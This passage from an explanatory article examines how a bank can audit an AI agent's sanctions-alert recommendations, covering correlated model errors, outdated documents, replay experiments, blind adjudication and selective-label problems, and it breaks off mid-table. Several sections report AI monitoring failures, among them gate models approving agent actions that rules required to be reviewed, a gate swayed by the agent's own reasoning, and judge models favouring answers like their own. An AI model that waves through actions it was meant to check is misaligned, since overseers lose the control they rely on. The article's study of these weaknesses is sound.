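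Now suppose the models are both wrong on the same 5% of alerts. Each still gets 10% wrong overall, so each is wrong alone on another 5%, and both are right on the remaining 85%. They agree on 90% of alerts, and about 5.6% of those shared answers (5/90) are wrong.

The models in both pairs are equally accurate. Out of 10,000 alerts, the independent pair agrees on 8,200 and gets 100 of those wrong, while the other pair agrees on 9,000 and gets 500 of those wrong. A bank that looked only at the agreement rate would pick the second pair, even though its agreed answers are more than four times as likely to be wrong.

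Researchers often report the *error correlation* ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two models that err on exactly the same cases. With error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the share of cases on which both models are wrong is

*s* = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)],

and the share of agreed answers that are wrong is *s* / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*s*). For two models with 90% accuracy, this gives:

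| Error correlation | Models agree on | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 3.3% |
| 0.44 (the 5% example) | 90% | 5.6% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Models choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

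Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A bank that buys models from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

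These percentages don't apply directly to the bank's alerts. The only options there are "escalate" and "dismiss", so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The useful measure is how often both are wrong on the same alert. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that accounts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are often right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

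similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the 5% example, observed agreement is 90% and expected agreement is 82%, so the similarity is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The full version uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option instead of only its final answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks tested. Harder questions explained little of this increase in similarity.

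The same paper also found that when models graded other models' answers, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, above the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B.

The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. This is a two-way choice like the bank's, and the models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times the rate for independent errors.

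These figures imply that two of the models are wrong together on about 5% of cases, almost the same as in the worked example. When the two agree, their answer would be wrong nearly 6% of the time, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent. A majority vote of all three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model. On 300 cases from a safety dataset, the majority vote scored 68%, below the average model's 71%.

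Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. For the three models this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Adding more models at the same correlation would not raise it above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

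Choosing models from different companies made no clear difference in the 400 cases. The error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, but agreement with a small model is still weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the small models were right only 66% of the time. If the leading models are wrong in 10% of cases, the formula gives an error rate of about 5% for an answer on which two of them agree and about 7% for an answer on which a leading and a small model agree.

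Legal questions are closer to the bank's policy extract. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models had an accuracy of 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. (This comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because nobody knows which model is best without an answer key.)

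Mistakes in the answer key can account for part of the measured correlation between models' errors. If the key is wrong, models that give the right answer all appear to make the same mistake. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions in which the relevant evidence was hard to find. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.43 with the original scoring and 0.21 after a provisional review of the scores. It was positive both times, but its size is uncertain.

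Nobody has fully explained why models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* attributes part of the correlation between leading models to questions that are hard for all of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and *decision models*, which return a category instead of writing text. The possible causes it suggests are overly literal reading, unwritten conventions, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but its data can't distinguish between them.

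Comparing the text that models write may help identify models with fewer errors in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Text with shared patterns shrinks more. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, adjusting for wrong options that most models tend to choose. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

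### When the saved state misleads every model

Replays add another source of shared error because every model receives the same saved state. If that state is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, models with completely different training can all make the same mistake.

Suppose the compliance department had changed paragraph 4.3 on 20 July, two weeks before the importer's alert. Under the new wording, a match on a name alone no longer counts as a partial match, so the agent should have dismissed the alert. But the search system still contained the old paragraph, so the source model received that version on 3 August.

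The auditor sends the saved state to four models from four companies, including the source model, and each escalates the alert in at least 16 of 20 replays. All four read the file correctly, but they applied a rule that the bank had already withdrawn. Adding a fifth model won't reveal that the rule is out of date. Someone has to notice it, or replay the alert with the current rule.

A model's own knowledge offers little protection against an outdated document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on questions whose correct answers had changed, along with one outdated document. The document overturned correct answers for every model in every subject tested, including law and policy. GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without a document, but the outdated one overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. A model's training covers some medicine but not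 the bank's internal rules, and the bank wants its agent to follow the policy it receives.

An outdated document can also be worse than none. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents, reports that models with only outdated passages often gave harmful wrong answers with great confidence, but were suitably uncertain when they had no relevant passage.

Errors of this kind limit how much additional models can help. Suppose the search system returns an outdated rule for 3% of alerts and every model follows it. Each model also makes independent mistakes, which bring its total error rate to 10%. When two models agree, they are wrong in 4.0% of cases, compared with 3.8% when three agree and 6.1% when ten agree. The rate is higher with ten models because one of them often errs alone on an alert the others got right, while all ten still agree on the alerts with the outdated rule.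 A bank that accepted only unanimous recommendations would therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

A missing fact can have the same effect. *DFAH-Bench*, also by Khatchadourian, includes a test of *gates*, models that approve or block an agent's actions before they run. A simulated bank's agent tried to give a customer access to a referral offer that had an expiry date, but the gates did not have the current date. The rules required a review, yet both gates usually approved the action. One approved all 40 requests, and the other, built on a different model, approved 20 of the 23 for which it returned a usable decision.

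The same case shows how persuasive text in the context can mislead a model. When the date showed that the offer had expired, the first gate still approved 18 of 20 requests if the context included the agent's own reasoning, but only 1 of 20 without it. The second gate blocked all 40 requests. A second model can therefore reveal this kind of error if it is less easily swayed. (Removing the reasoning also shortened the context, and this was a single case chosen for closer study, so the numbers say little about how often this happens.)

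The bank's own instructions can also be leading. If they include "when in doubt, escalate", every model may escalate the importer's alert because of that sentence. Their agreement then shows that the instruction works, but it isn't evidence that the payment looked suspicious.

### What a repeated decision can hide

*DFAH-Bench* also compares decisions and tool calls in repeated runs of newer models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran three times on 50 transaction alerts and 50 faulty data records. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

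| Part of the run compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools in the same order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even when all three decisions agreed, the full sequence of tool calls varied in about two thirds of cases. In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated all three times. But one run's search for similar past cases found nothing because its search term was slightly different, while the other two runs found a record of 50 earlier escalations. The agreement may be reassuring if the decision didn't depend on that record, but if it should have, the run that missed the record was right by luck.

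Some of the variation is harmless, because the comparison requires exact matches and so counts differences in how the agent words a reason it passes to a tool. The comparison also leaves out ten of the 200 case groups, which lacked a valid record.

The paper's July runs are new, but its older runs appear to be largely the same records as those in Khatchadourian's earlier study of financial agents. The tasks, several models and known logging faults match, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs agree on the decision in 81 of 100 cases in both studies. The older runs therefore don't independently confirm the earlier study's results.

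Agreement also can't reveal what is missing from every record. In another experiment, two small models completed 48 runs on simple accounting problems, and repeated runs matched perfectly. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from every record and, in a second version, every tool call. The records still matched perfectly. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only half of the runs, because the tools were optional in the others. Comparing the records with a separate log, made when each tool finished, caught every deletion. The same program produced both the records and the log, though, so a fault that affected both would have gone unnoticed.

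At the bank, for example, a logging program might always drop the second page of a customer profile. Every replay model would then receive the same incomplete file, and their agreement would not reveal that anything was missing.

A model can also be consistently wrong. In another test, the two gates judged 108 situations with known rules three times each. One third of the actions were permitted, one third were forbidden, and the rest lacked necessary evidence.

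| | Gate that writes its decision | Gate that picks a category |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between repeated decisions | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that match the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations judged wrongly all three times | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |
| Approved despite missing evidence | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

The more consistent gate was much less accurate. Its errors that swap "block" and "review" matter less than others, because both stop the action. The correct answers come from rules written for the test, and no person independently checked them.

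### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement can raise confidence in an answer a lot, especially when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered questions from several benchmarks. The table compares accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those where all four gave the same answer.

| Benchmark | All questions | Unanimous answers | Share of questions with a unanimous answer |
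|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 85% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 92.5% | 53% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 100% | 33% |

All three are sets of mathematics problems. On OlympiadBench, about 75% of all answers were right, compared with about 92% of unanimous ones. The AIME result looks perfect but covers only about ten problems. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time, which the paper attributes to shared errors.

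Mathematics problems suit this method because two models that make different mistakes usually get different numbers. If two models with 90% accuracy err independently and choose at random among nine wrong answers, an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.14% of the time. With only two possible answers, the rate rises to 1.2%. The bank's choice between "escalate" and "dismiss" is therefore among the least favourable cases for this method.

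*FORUM* (2026) reports a similar benefit when models locate an object in a picture from a phrase describing it. Answers were right 31% of the time when only one of three models gave them, 60% when two did and 85% when all three did. An answer that one model gave repeatedly but the others contradicted was right only a third of the time. Here errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.47) than between models from the same family (0.63).

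*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of a leading model's runs gave the same answer to a question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Many of these errors also appeared under different prompts and, in a small check, in models from other companies.

The home-care test gives the most realistic estimate for an agent's recommendations. Where the second model agreed, the error rate was about 9% instead of 13.4%, a far smaller improvement than in the mathematics tests.

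The bank can measure the benefit for its own models by having compliance officers check 200 randomly chosen alerts on which the models agree. If both models are 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the officers should find two or three wrong recommendations. If the models are equally accurate but are both wrong on 5% of all alerts, the officers should find about eleven. The officers need the policy that applied on the day and access to customer records the agent didn't request. If they read only the saved state, they would also apply the withdrawn paragraph and mark the importer's escalation as correct.

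## How does a reviewer find the cause of a disagreement?

Model A escalates the importer's alert in 80% of runs and model B in 60%. The difference may come from an error, missing information in the file, an unclear policy or different priorities. An auditor who reads the models' answers side by side will probably find a sentence that seems to explain the difference, but such a sentence is weak evidence of the cause.

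*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. Suppose A quotes the policy extract whenever it escalates. It may escalate because of the extract, or it may quote the extract to support a verdict it would have given anyway. To find out, the auditor has to change the extract and run the model again. Language models aren't good at finding causes by reading either. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best model identified the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14% of the time.

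A sensible order of work is:

1. Rule out format and parser faults.
2. Repeat both models on the unchanged saved state.
3. Find the first step at which the runs part.
4. Change one element of the saved state and replay it on both models.

The first two steps, checking the parser and the translated request, may reveal the cause. In *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025), GPT and Llama models labelled sentences from environmental organisations and disagreed 21,310 times. Llama's answer was in the wrong format in 27% of these cases, and GPT's was in 3%. Some of the inputs were short sentences such as "What else can you do?", which a model could mistake for a request. If the parser and the translated request are correct, repeated runs show whether the gap between the models is larger than chance would explain. If one model gives a particular answer in 80% of runs and the other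 in 60%, this takes about 80 runs of each model.

### Where do two runs part?

An auditor who replayed only the last call can go straight to the fourth step. After a replay of the whole run, it helps to know where the models first acted differently.

The reviewer needs to find the first difference in what the agent did. Comparing the texts word for word doesn't help, because the wording can differ early even between runs of the same model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one coding model typically differed from the fifth token on, and from about the 56th at temperature zero.

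In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) looked for such differences in an agent that answers questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each and compared every pair of runs on the same question. A language model judged that the answers differed in 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs, or 24%. The researchers then classified each of these pairs by the first step where the runs acted differently.

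| First difference | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Number, type or wording of searches | 43.9% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run takes more steps | 12.2% |
| Tools or document collections chosen | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

In a fifth of the differing pairs, the runs diverged in the first round because the agent sent a different number of searches at once. In 185 pairs, the runs followed the same path but stated contradictory facts. The percentages depend on how similar two searches must be to count as the same, and Gupta and colleagues didn't try other thresholds.

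The first difference between the runs may not be the cause of the disagreement. For example, one model may run four searches and another three, yet both may find the same page. The auditor can test whether a difference matters by swapping the search results. If A searched for the rules on partial matches and B for the rules on new payees, the auditor can give B the paragraph that A found. If B's escalation rate then matches A's, the difference in searches explains the gap.

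Shah points out that when a reviewer has the model redo a step to see whether the outcome changes, every later step is redrawn too, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. He therefore looks for the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than chance. Runs can also look alike after they have begun to differ. *AgentDiff* (2026) compared 1,800 runs of a small Qwen model after changes to the task's wording. Changes that affected the meaning usually left the agent's first action the same, but its reasoning drifted starting at the second step.

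### Can models find the point for the auditor?

In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of a project on training data for coding agents. The agent had tried each of 300 software problems five times, and on 51 of them some attempts succeeded and others failed. For each of these problems, the researchers paired the most similar successful and failed attempts. Two models, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then audited the 51 pairs separately.

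In the first of two stages, the auditor saw both complete runs and their outcomes and located the earliest difference that mattered, ignoring harmless ones such as reading files in a different order. For the second stage, the researchers removed the outcomes, everything after that point and any sign of which run had succeeded. The auditor then judged whether both next actions were reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. It did this twice, with the order of the two runs swapped the second time.

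The main results cover 43 pairs and exclude eight others in which the failed attempt timed out or crashed. The two auditors, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed in 40 of the 43 pairs on whether there was a meaningful difference. When both found one, they usually placed it at the same step, with a median distance of zero. But they agreed on whether both actions were reasonable in only 60.5% of the pairs. GLM-5.1 answered yes in 31 pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 26, so chance alone would produce about 55% agreement. When both auditors were given the same point to judge, agreement was still only 64.3%, on a smaller set of 28 pairs.

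GLM-5.1 produced both runs in each pair, so the study compares two auditors, not two agents, and one auditor was reviewing its own model's work. No person checked the answers. Still, the result suggests that the bank could have models find the point where two runs diverge and have compliance officers judge whether both choices were defensible.

### Changing one thing at a time

For the importer's alert, the auditor could try these edits.

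| Edit | Example | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a document | delete the policy extract | the model was relying on it |
| Correct or add a fact | give the director's date of birth, which rules out the match | if both models now dismiss, they had handled the missing date differently |
| Clarify an instruction | state that five quiet years are "reasonable grounds" | if both models now dismiss, they had read the phrase differently |
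| Reverse the order | put the customer profile after the sanctions result | position influenced the recommendation, which it shouldn't |

The last edit is worth trying because models have different position biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of models that grade text with a scoring guide, found that some favour the first position and others the last.

Adding a date of birth or clearly defining "reasonable grounds" can each remove the whole disagreement. The phrase doesn't need interpreting if the date is known, and the date matters much less once the phrase is clear. The auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that either one was the sole cause. Shah describes the same problem with two steps that cause a failure only together. Testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible, so he averages each step's effect over combinations of steps. In a synthetic case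 where both steps were needed, they received nearly equal shares of the responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45.

Every edit needs an unedited control, run at the same time and in the same way. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this into a benchmark in which models diagnose the failures of an agent that works for an online retailer. The diagnosing model picks a step and replaces the agent's action there, and the agent continues from that point five times. The score is

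success rate after the new action − success rate after repeating the original action.

The second term removes successes that the agent would have had on another try without the repair. It averaged 3.5% on 62 failures because the researchers had kept cases that fail reliably. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. Canale and Soulis note that a repair can work even if it isn't made where the failure began. Similarly, an edit that makes two models agree may not be where their disagreement began.

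The unedited replay used as a control also has to match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of a test environment five times in each of 24 situations. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 situations, and in 20 when tools failed more often. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool would fail. If the auditor's unedited replays match each other but not what the agent did in August, the edited replays will test a different case.

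Some edits change more than the auditor intends. For example, deleting a paragraph also shortens the file, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a placebo, such as a neutral text of the same length. They also list an edit that changes only the apparent author of a text and keeps the wording. In an experiment they cite, models corrected a false claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own earlier reasoning. The auditor could use this edit on the source model's comment that the alert "probably needs an investigator".

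A second person should check the edited file. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers examined 400 edited cases from rule-based decisions and judged what the edited evidence showed before learning what the edit was meant to do. If the auditor changes something early in a whole run, the agent also has to continue live from that point. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) changes one fact in a retrieved document and lets the agent react, because a finished transcript with an altered fact can't show whether the agent would have noticed the error.

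### The alert without its policy extract

Suppose the auditor deletes the policy extract and runs each model another twenty times. The rates are invented.

| | With the extract | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A escalates | 80% | 30% |
| Model B escalates | 60% | 60% |

A's escalation rate falls by 50 points, far more than chance would explain in twenty runs. The extract was therefore a major reason for A's escalations. Without it, A would usually treat six quiet years as enough.

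The extract raises A's rate by about 50 points and hardly changes B's. A's rate is 20 points higher than B's with the extract and 30 points lower without it. The extract therefore didn't cause the disagreement in the sense that the models would agree without it.

B's zero change is a rough estimate. With twenty runs of each version, its 95% interval is about −30 to +30 points. To narrow that to 10 points either way, the auditor would need about 185 runs with the extract and 185 without.

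Even if removing the extract really leaves B's rate unchanged, B may have read the extract and used it. B may already know from its training that banks escalate partial matches, or the bank's instructions may repeat the rule. The extract's first half may also push B towards escalation while "reasonable grounds" pushes it towards dismissal, so that the two effects cancel out. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes a general weakness of removal tests. If evidence appears more than once, removing one copy changes little, so the evidence looks less important than it is. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used removal to tell whether a model had taken a claim from a passage or from elsewhere, such as its own memory. Across six models, removing one passage gave an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing.

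Reversing the rule is a stronger test than removing it. The auditor can replace the extract with one under which a partial match does not call for escalation. If B drops to 20%, it follows the extract and defaults to the original rule without it. If B stays at 60%, it is probably ignoring the policy, which would worry the bank more than the original disagreement did.

None of these results shows whether "escalate" was right. A follows the policy more visibly, but it could still be misreading "reasonable grounds".

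### Does an agent use its record of past outcomes?

The importer's file contained no memory, but many agents keep a log of what they tried and how well it worked. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, apply the method of single edits to such logs. Suppose a log gives strategy X a score of 0.9 and strategy Y a score of 0.1, and the agent picks X. It may have used the scores, but it may also prefer the name X or whatever comes first in the log. ReplayLens separates these possibilities with four edits:

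- exchange the scores, so that X has 0.1 and Y has 0.9;
- move each strategy with its own score to a new position;
- rename the strategies in both the log and the list of options;
- move the names but leave the scores where they are, which changes both the pairing and the position.

An agent that uses the scores should change its choice after the first edit and keep it after the second and third. To correct for chance, the researchers call the model twice on each version and calculate the excess disagreement between two histories instead of between two models.

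In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra chose among four strategies for selecting training data, based on 24 past results. Exchanging the scores changed 81% of its choices after the correction. Moving intact records or renaming the strategies throughout changed none of them. Astra always picked the strategy with the best average score, even when the scores were false. Because Xu and colleagues designed these histories to make competing rules give different answers, the 81% doesn't predict how often a faulty log would change an ordinary decision.

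New evidence didn't reliably undo the harm from exchanged scores. In another test, Astra started from eight past trials, ran three new experiments and then submitted a final design. Exchanging the scores lowered the average quality of its designs from 0.618 to 0.359, below the 0.443 of a simple random search. In 24 debugging tasks, exchanged scores changed the agent's first choice 60% of the time but its final choice only 17%, because the agent could see its patches fail.

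The study also found that when a memory drops its oldest entries, loading the same log in a different order changes which records the memory keeps, and this changed 57% of Astra's choices. A bank that restores its agent's memory from a backup could therefore cause two runs of the same model to disagree if the entries load in a different order.

Past decisions can mislead an agent just as past scores can. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tests a safeguard in which a second model decides each past case again from its facts before the agent sees it. This safeguard can itself introduce differences. Even when every stored decision was correct, it changed 22% to 30% of the new decisions, while just repeating the run changed 15%.

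### Asking people who was right

Once the auditor knows why two models disagree, someone may still have to decide which recommendation was right. This is called *adjudication*, and its design can easily favour one side.

Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), labeling the author as human or AI shifted people's choices between literary texts by 14 percentage points and AI judges' choices by 34. A compliance officer who knows that one answer comes from the expensive new model may likewise favor it.

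*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that model judges prefer their own medical answers even when the models' names are hidden. Showing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. The judges presumably respond to familiar style or reasoning, so hiding names isn't enough, and neither of the models that disagree should review the disagreement.

The sample should include cases on which the models agree. If the home-care test had counted every agreement as correct, the recorded decisions would have looked 94.5% accurate instead of the estimated 86.6%. The same problem arises in medicine when researchers retest only conflicting results. The US regulator, the FDA, singles out this practice in its guidance on diagnostic tests, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of the field, says that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. *Clinical Performance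 of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports that a third test agreed with the new product in 55 of 86 conflicts, but the researchers didn't use this to decide which results were correct.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a workable method. Two reviewers judged 300 cases in separate random orders without seeing each other's answers. The 67 cases set aside for a further decision included 25 disagreements and 24 cases from a 10% sample of those where the reviewers had agreed and nothing looked wrong.

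A majority vote of the models is a poor substitute for investigating why they disagree. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three AI readers labelled administrative texts as research or not, and they split on 152. The adjudicated answer went against the majority on 53 of these (35%). However, the adjudication wasn't blind, left out the texts on which the readers agreed, and recorded no reasons.

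Finally, the form should allow reviewers to accept both answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters for one answer with letting them mark every reasonable one. Suppose six of ten officers choose "escalate" for the importer and four choose "dismiss". They may disagree, or all ten may find both answers acceptable and have picked one because the form required it. If they disagree, the bank should settle its policy before retraining or replacing a model. If they accept both answers, it may not need to do anything.

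### When a newer model disagrees with past decisions

When the bank tests a new model on old alerts, it gets hundreds of disagreements at once instead of one, and it has already acted on the original decisions. *The Agent Backfill Problem*, a tianpan.co blog post that offers arguments but no data, distinguishes three things a company may mean by replaying its past. The company can score the new model on a sample, list every old decision that the new model would have made differently, or let the new model act on its answers. The last is dangerous because the agent could refund a customer twice or apologize for something the customer never noticed.

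Suppose the bank replays 10,000 alerts and the new model differs on 400. Each recorded decision came from a single run, so some of the 400 differences will disappear when the bank runs both models again. Officers should review the rest, along with some cases where the models agreed, because a remaining difference doesn't necessarily mean the old model was wrong. They might start with alerts that the old model dismissed and the new one escalates, because a sanctioned payee may still be receiving money. Reopening a needless escalation can't recover the nine days the importer lost, although the bank might owe it an explanation.

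The bank also has to check whether a decision was wrong when it was made or the rule has changed since. *Quipu* (2026) describes a database that keeps old versions of both rules and data. After a rule was amended, all 50 recorded decisions that had passed it still passed under the version in force at the time, and all failed under the new version. A system that kept only the latest rule would have wrongly reported 50 errors. If the compliance department has rewritten paragraph 4.3 since August, the bank should replay the alerts with the old wording to judge the old decisions, and use the new wording only to find cases that need attention today.

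A changed rule doesn't always affect a decision either. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to refund $80. The refund can go ahead if someone changes the refund limit to $90, but the agent must stop if the new limit is $50. The study concerns actions an agent hasn't taken yet, but the bank can sort its old alerts in the same way and reopen only those whose reasons no longer hold.

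tianpan.co suggests deciding in advance, for each type of decision, whether reopening is required, optional or forbidden, and naming a person who can sign that choice. For the bank, that should happen before the replay, because once the list of 400 alerts exists, leaving it unread is also a decision that someone may have to defend.

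## Can a recommendation be judged by what happened afterwards?

Suppose the bank's investigator obtains the director's date of birth, and he turns out to be thirty years younger than the man on the sanctions list. The escalation has achieved nothing except to delay the importer's payment by nine days. In hindsight, "dismiss" would have been the better recommendation, but nobody at the bank had the date of birth on 3 August, so the file given to the model could not have included it.

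### Good decisions that look like mistakes

Suppose one in a hundred partial matches like this one is genuine, paying a sanctioned person costs the bank €1 million, and an escalation costs €2,000 in staff time and goodwill. Dismissing the alert then has an expected cost of 0.01 × €1,000,000 = €10,000, so the bank should escalate. But 99 out of 100 such escalations will turn out to be unnecessary, and an auditor who scored each recommendation by its outcome would mark those 99 wrong even though escalating is the better policy.

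US bank examiners follow a similar principle. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual that federal regulators share, covers the reports that banks must file about suspicious activity. It calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to concentrate on the bank's decision process, using individual decisions mainly to test that process. If a bank followed its own procedures and decided not to file, examiners shouldn't criticise it unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. (The manual refers examiners to newer guidance from 2021 and 2025 on some points, including how to document a decision not to file.)

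Outcomes are more useful in large numbers. If 300 escalations like the importer's all prove unnecessary, the estimate of one in a hundred is doubtful, because at that rate this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the true rate were one in a thousand, dismissing would cost €1,000 on average and be the better choice. The bank can use outcomes to correct the probabilities behind its policy, but a single outcome is poor evidence of whether a recommendation was sound.

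### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even a large number of cases doesn't help if the outcomes are missing. The bank held the importer's payment, so it can't observe what would have happened if the money had gone out on 3 August. If it had dismissed the alert, nobody would have investigated the director, and the bank would have learned of a problem only if someone reported one. Let *Y*(escalate) and *Y*(dismiss) be the two possible outcomes of one alert. The bank observes at most one, and its decision determines which.

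Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student while advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment data for every loan its officers approved, so he could check whether borrowers defaulted on loans that a model would have refused. But he couldn't check applications that the model would have approved and the officers refused, because those loans were never made.

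The missing cases also distort any model trained on the rest. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates how likely an outcome is for a person whom the humans had already selected, rather than for any given person. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem gets worse if the decision maker knew things that aren't in the record. For example, an officer who had just spoken to the importer on the phone may have released the payment for reasons that aren't in the file.

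The auditor can still work out limits on how many problems the new model's dismissals would have caused. Suppose the bank dismissed 7,000 of 10,000 alerts and escalated 3,000. The new model would dismiss 6,800 of the alerts the bank dismissed and 500 of those it escalated, or 7,300 in total. Of the 6,800 alerts that both would dismiss, 14 led to a known problem. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would have, so the total is between 14 and 514, a rate of 0.2% to 7%. The range is wide because the outcomes of those 500 dismissals are unknown, and they are the ones the auditor most wants to know about.

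Investigators' findings can narrow the range. If they reliably cleared 490 of the 500, the worst case falls to 24 problems. The lender had no such findings for the people it refused. But the bank also has no findings for the 200 alerts that the new model would escalate, because it dismissed them without investigating.

D'Amour's article comments on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who prove that a randomised trial can measure how showing officers a model's recommendation changes their error rate, despite the missing outcomes. The bank could run such a trial by assigning alerts at random to officers who see the recommendation and officers who don't. For a model that only makes recommendations on old cases, the data still give only a range, although D'Amour notes that combining both halves of the trial narrows that range. The result assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision for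 that case, not on who made it or on decisions in other cases.

### An estimator that keeps only matching decisions

Recommender systems have the same problem. A news site knows whether a visitor clicked on the article it displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, describe a solution they also call replay. Their replay goes through old cases one at a time and asks the new system what it would have chosen. If its choice matches the logged action, the case counts, with the outcome that really followed. Otherwise the case is thrown away. The estimate is

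*V* = Σ *mᵢrᵢ* / Σ *mᵢ*,

where *rᵢ* is the outcome of case *i*, scored from 0 to 1, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the bank had tossed a coin to decide eight low-risk alerts, and later scored each decision 1 if it turned out well and 0 if it didn't.

| Alert | Coin's decision | Score | New model's choice | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | escalate | 0 | escalate | yes |
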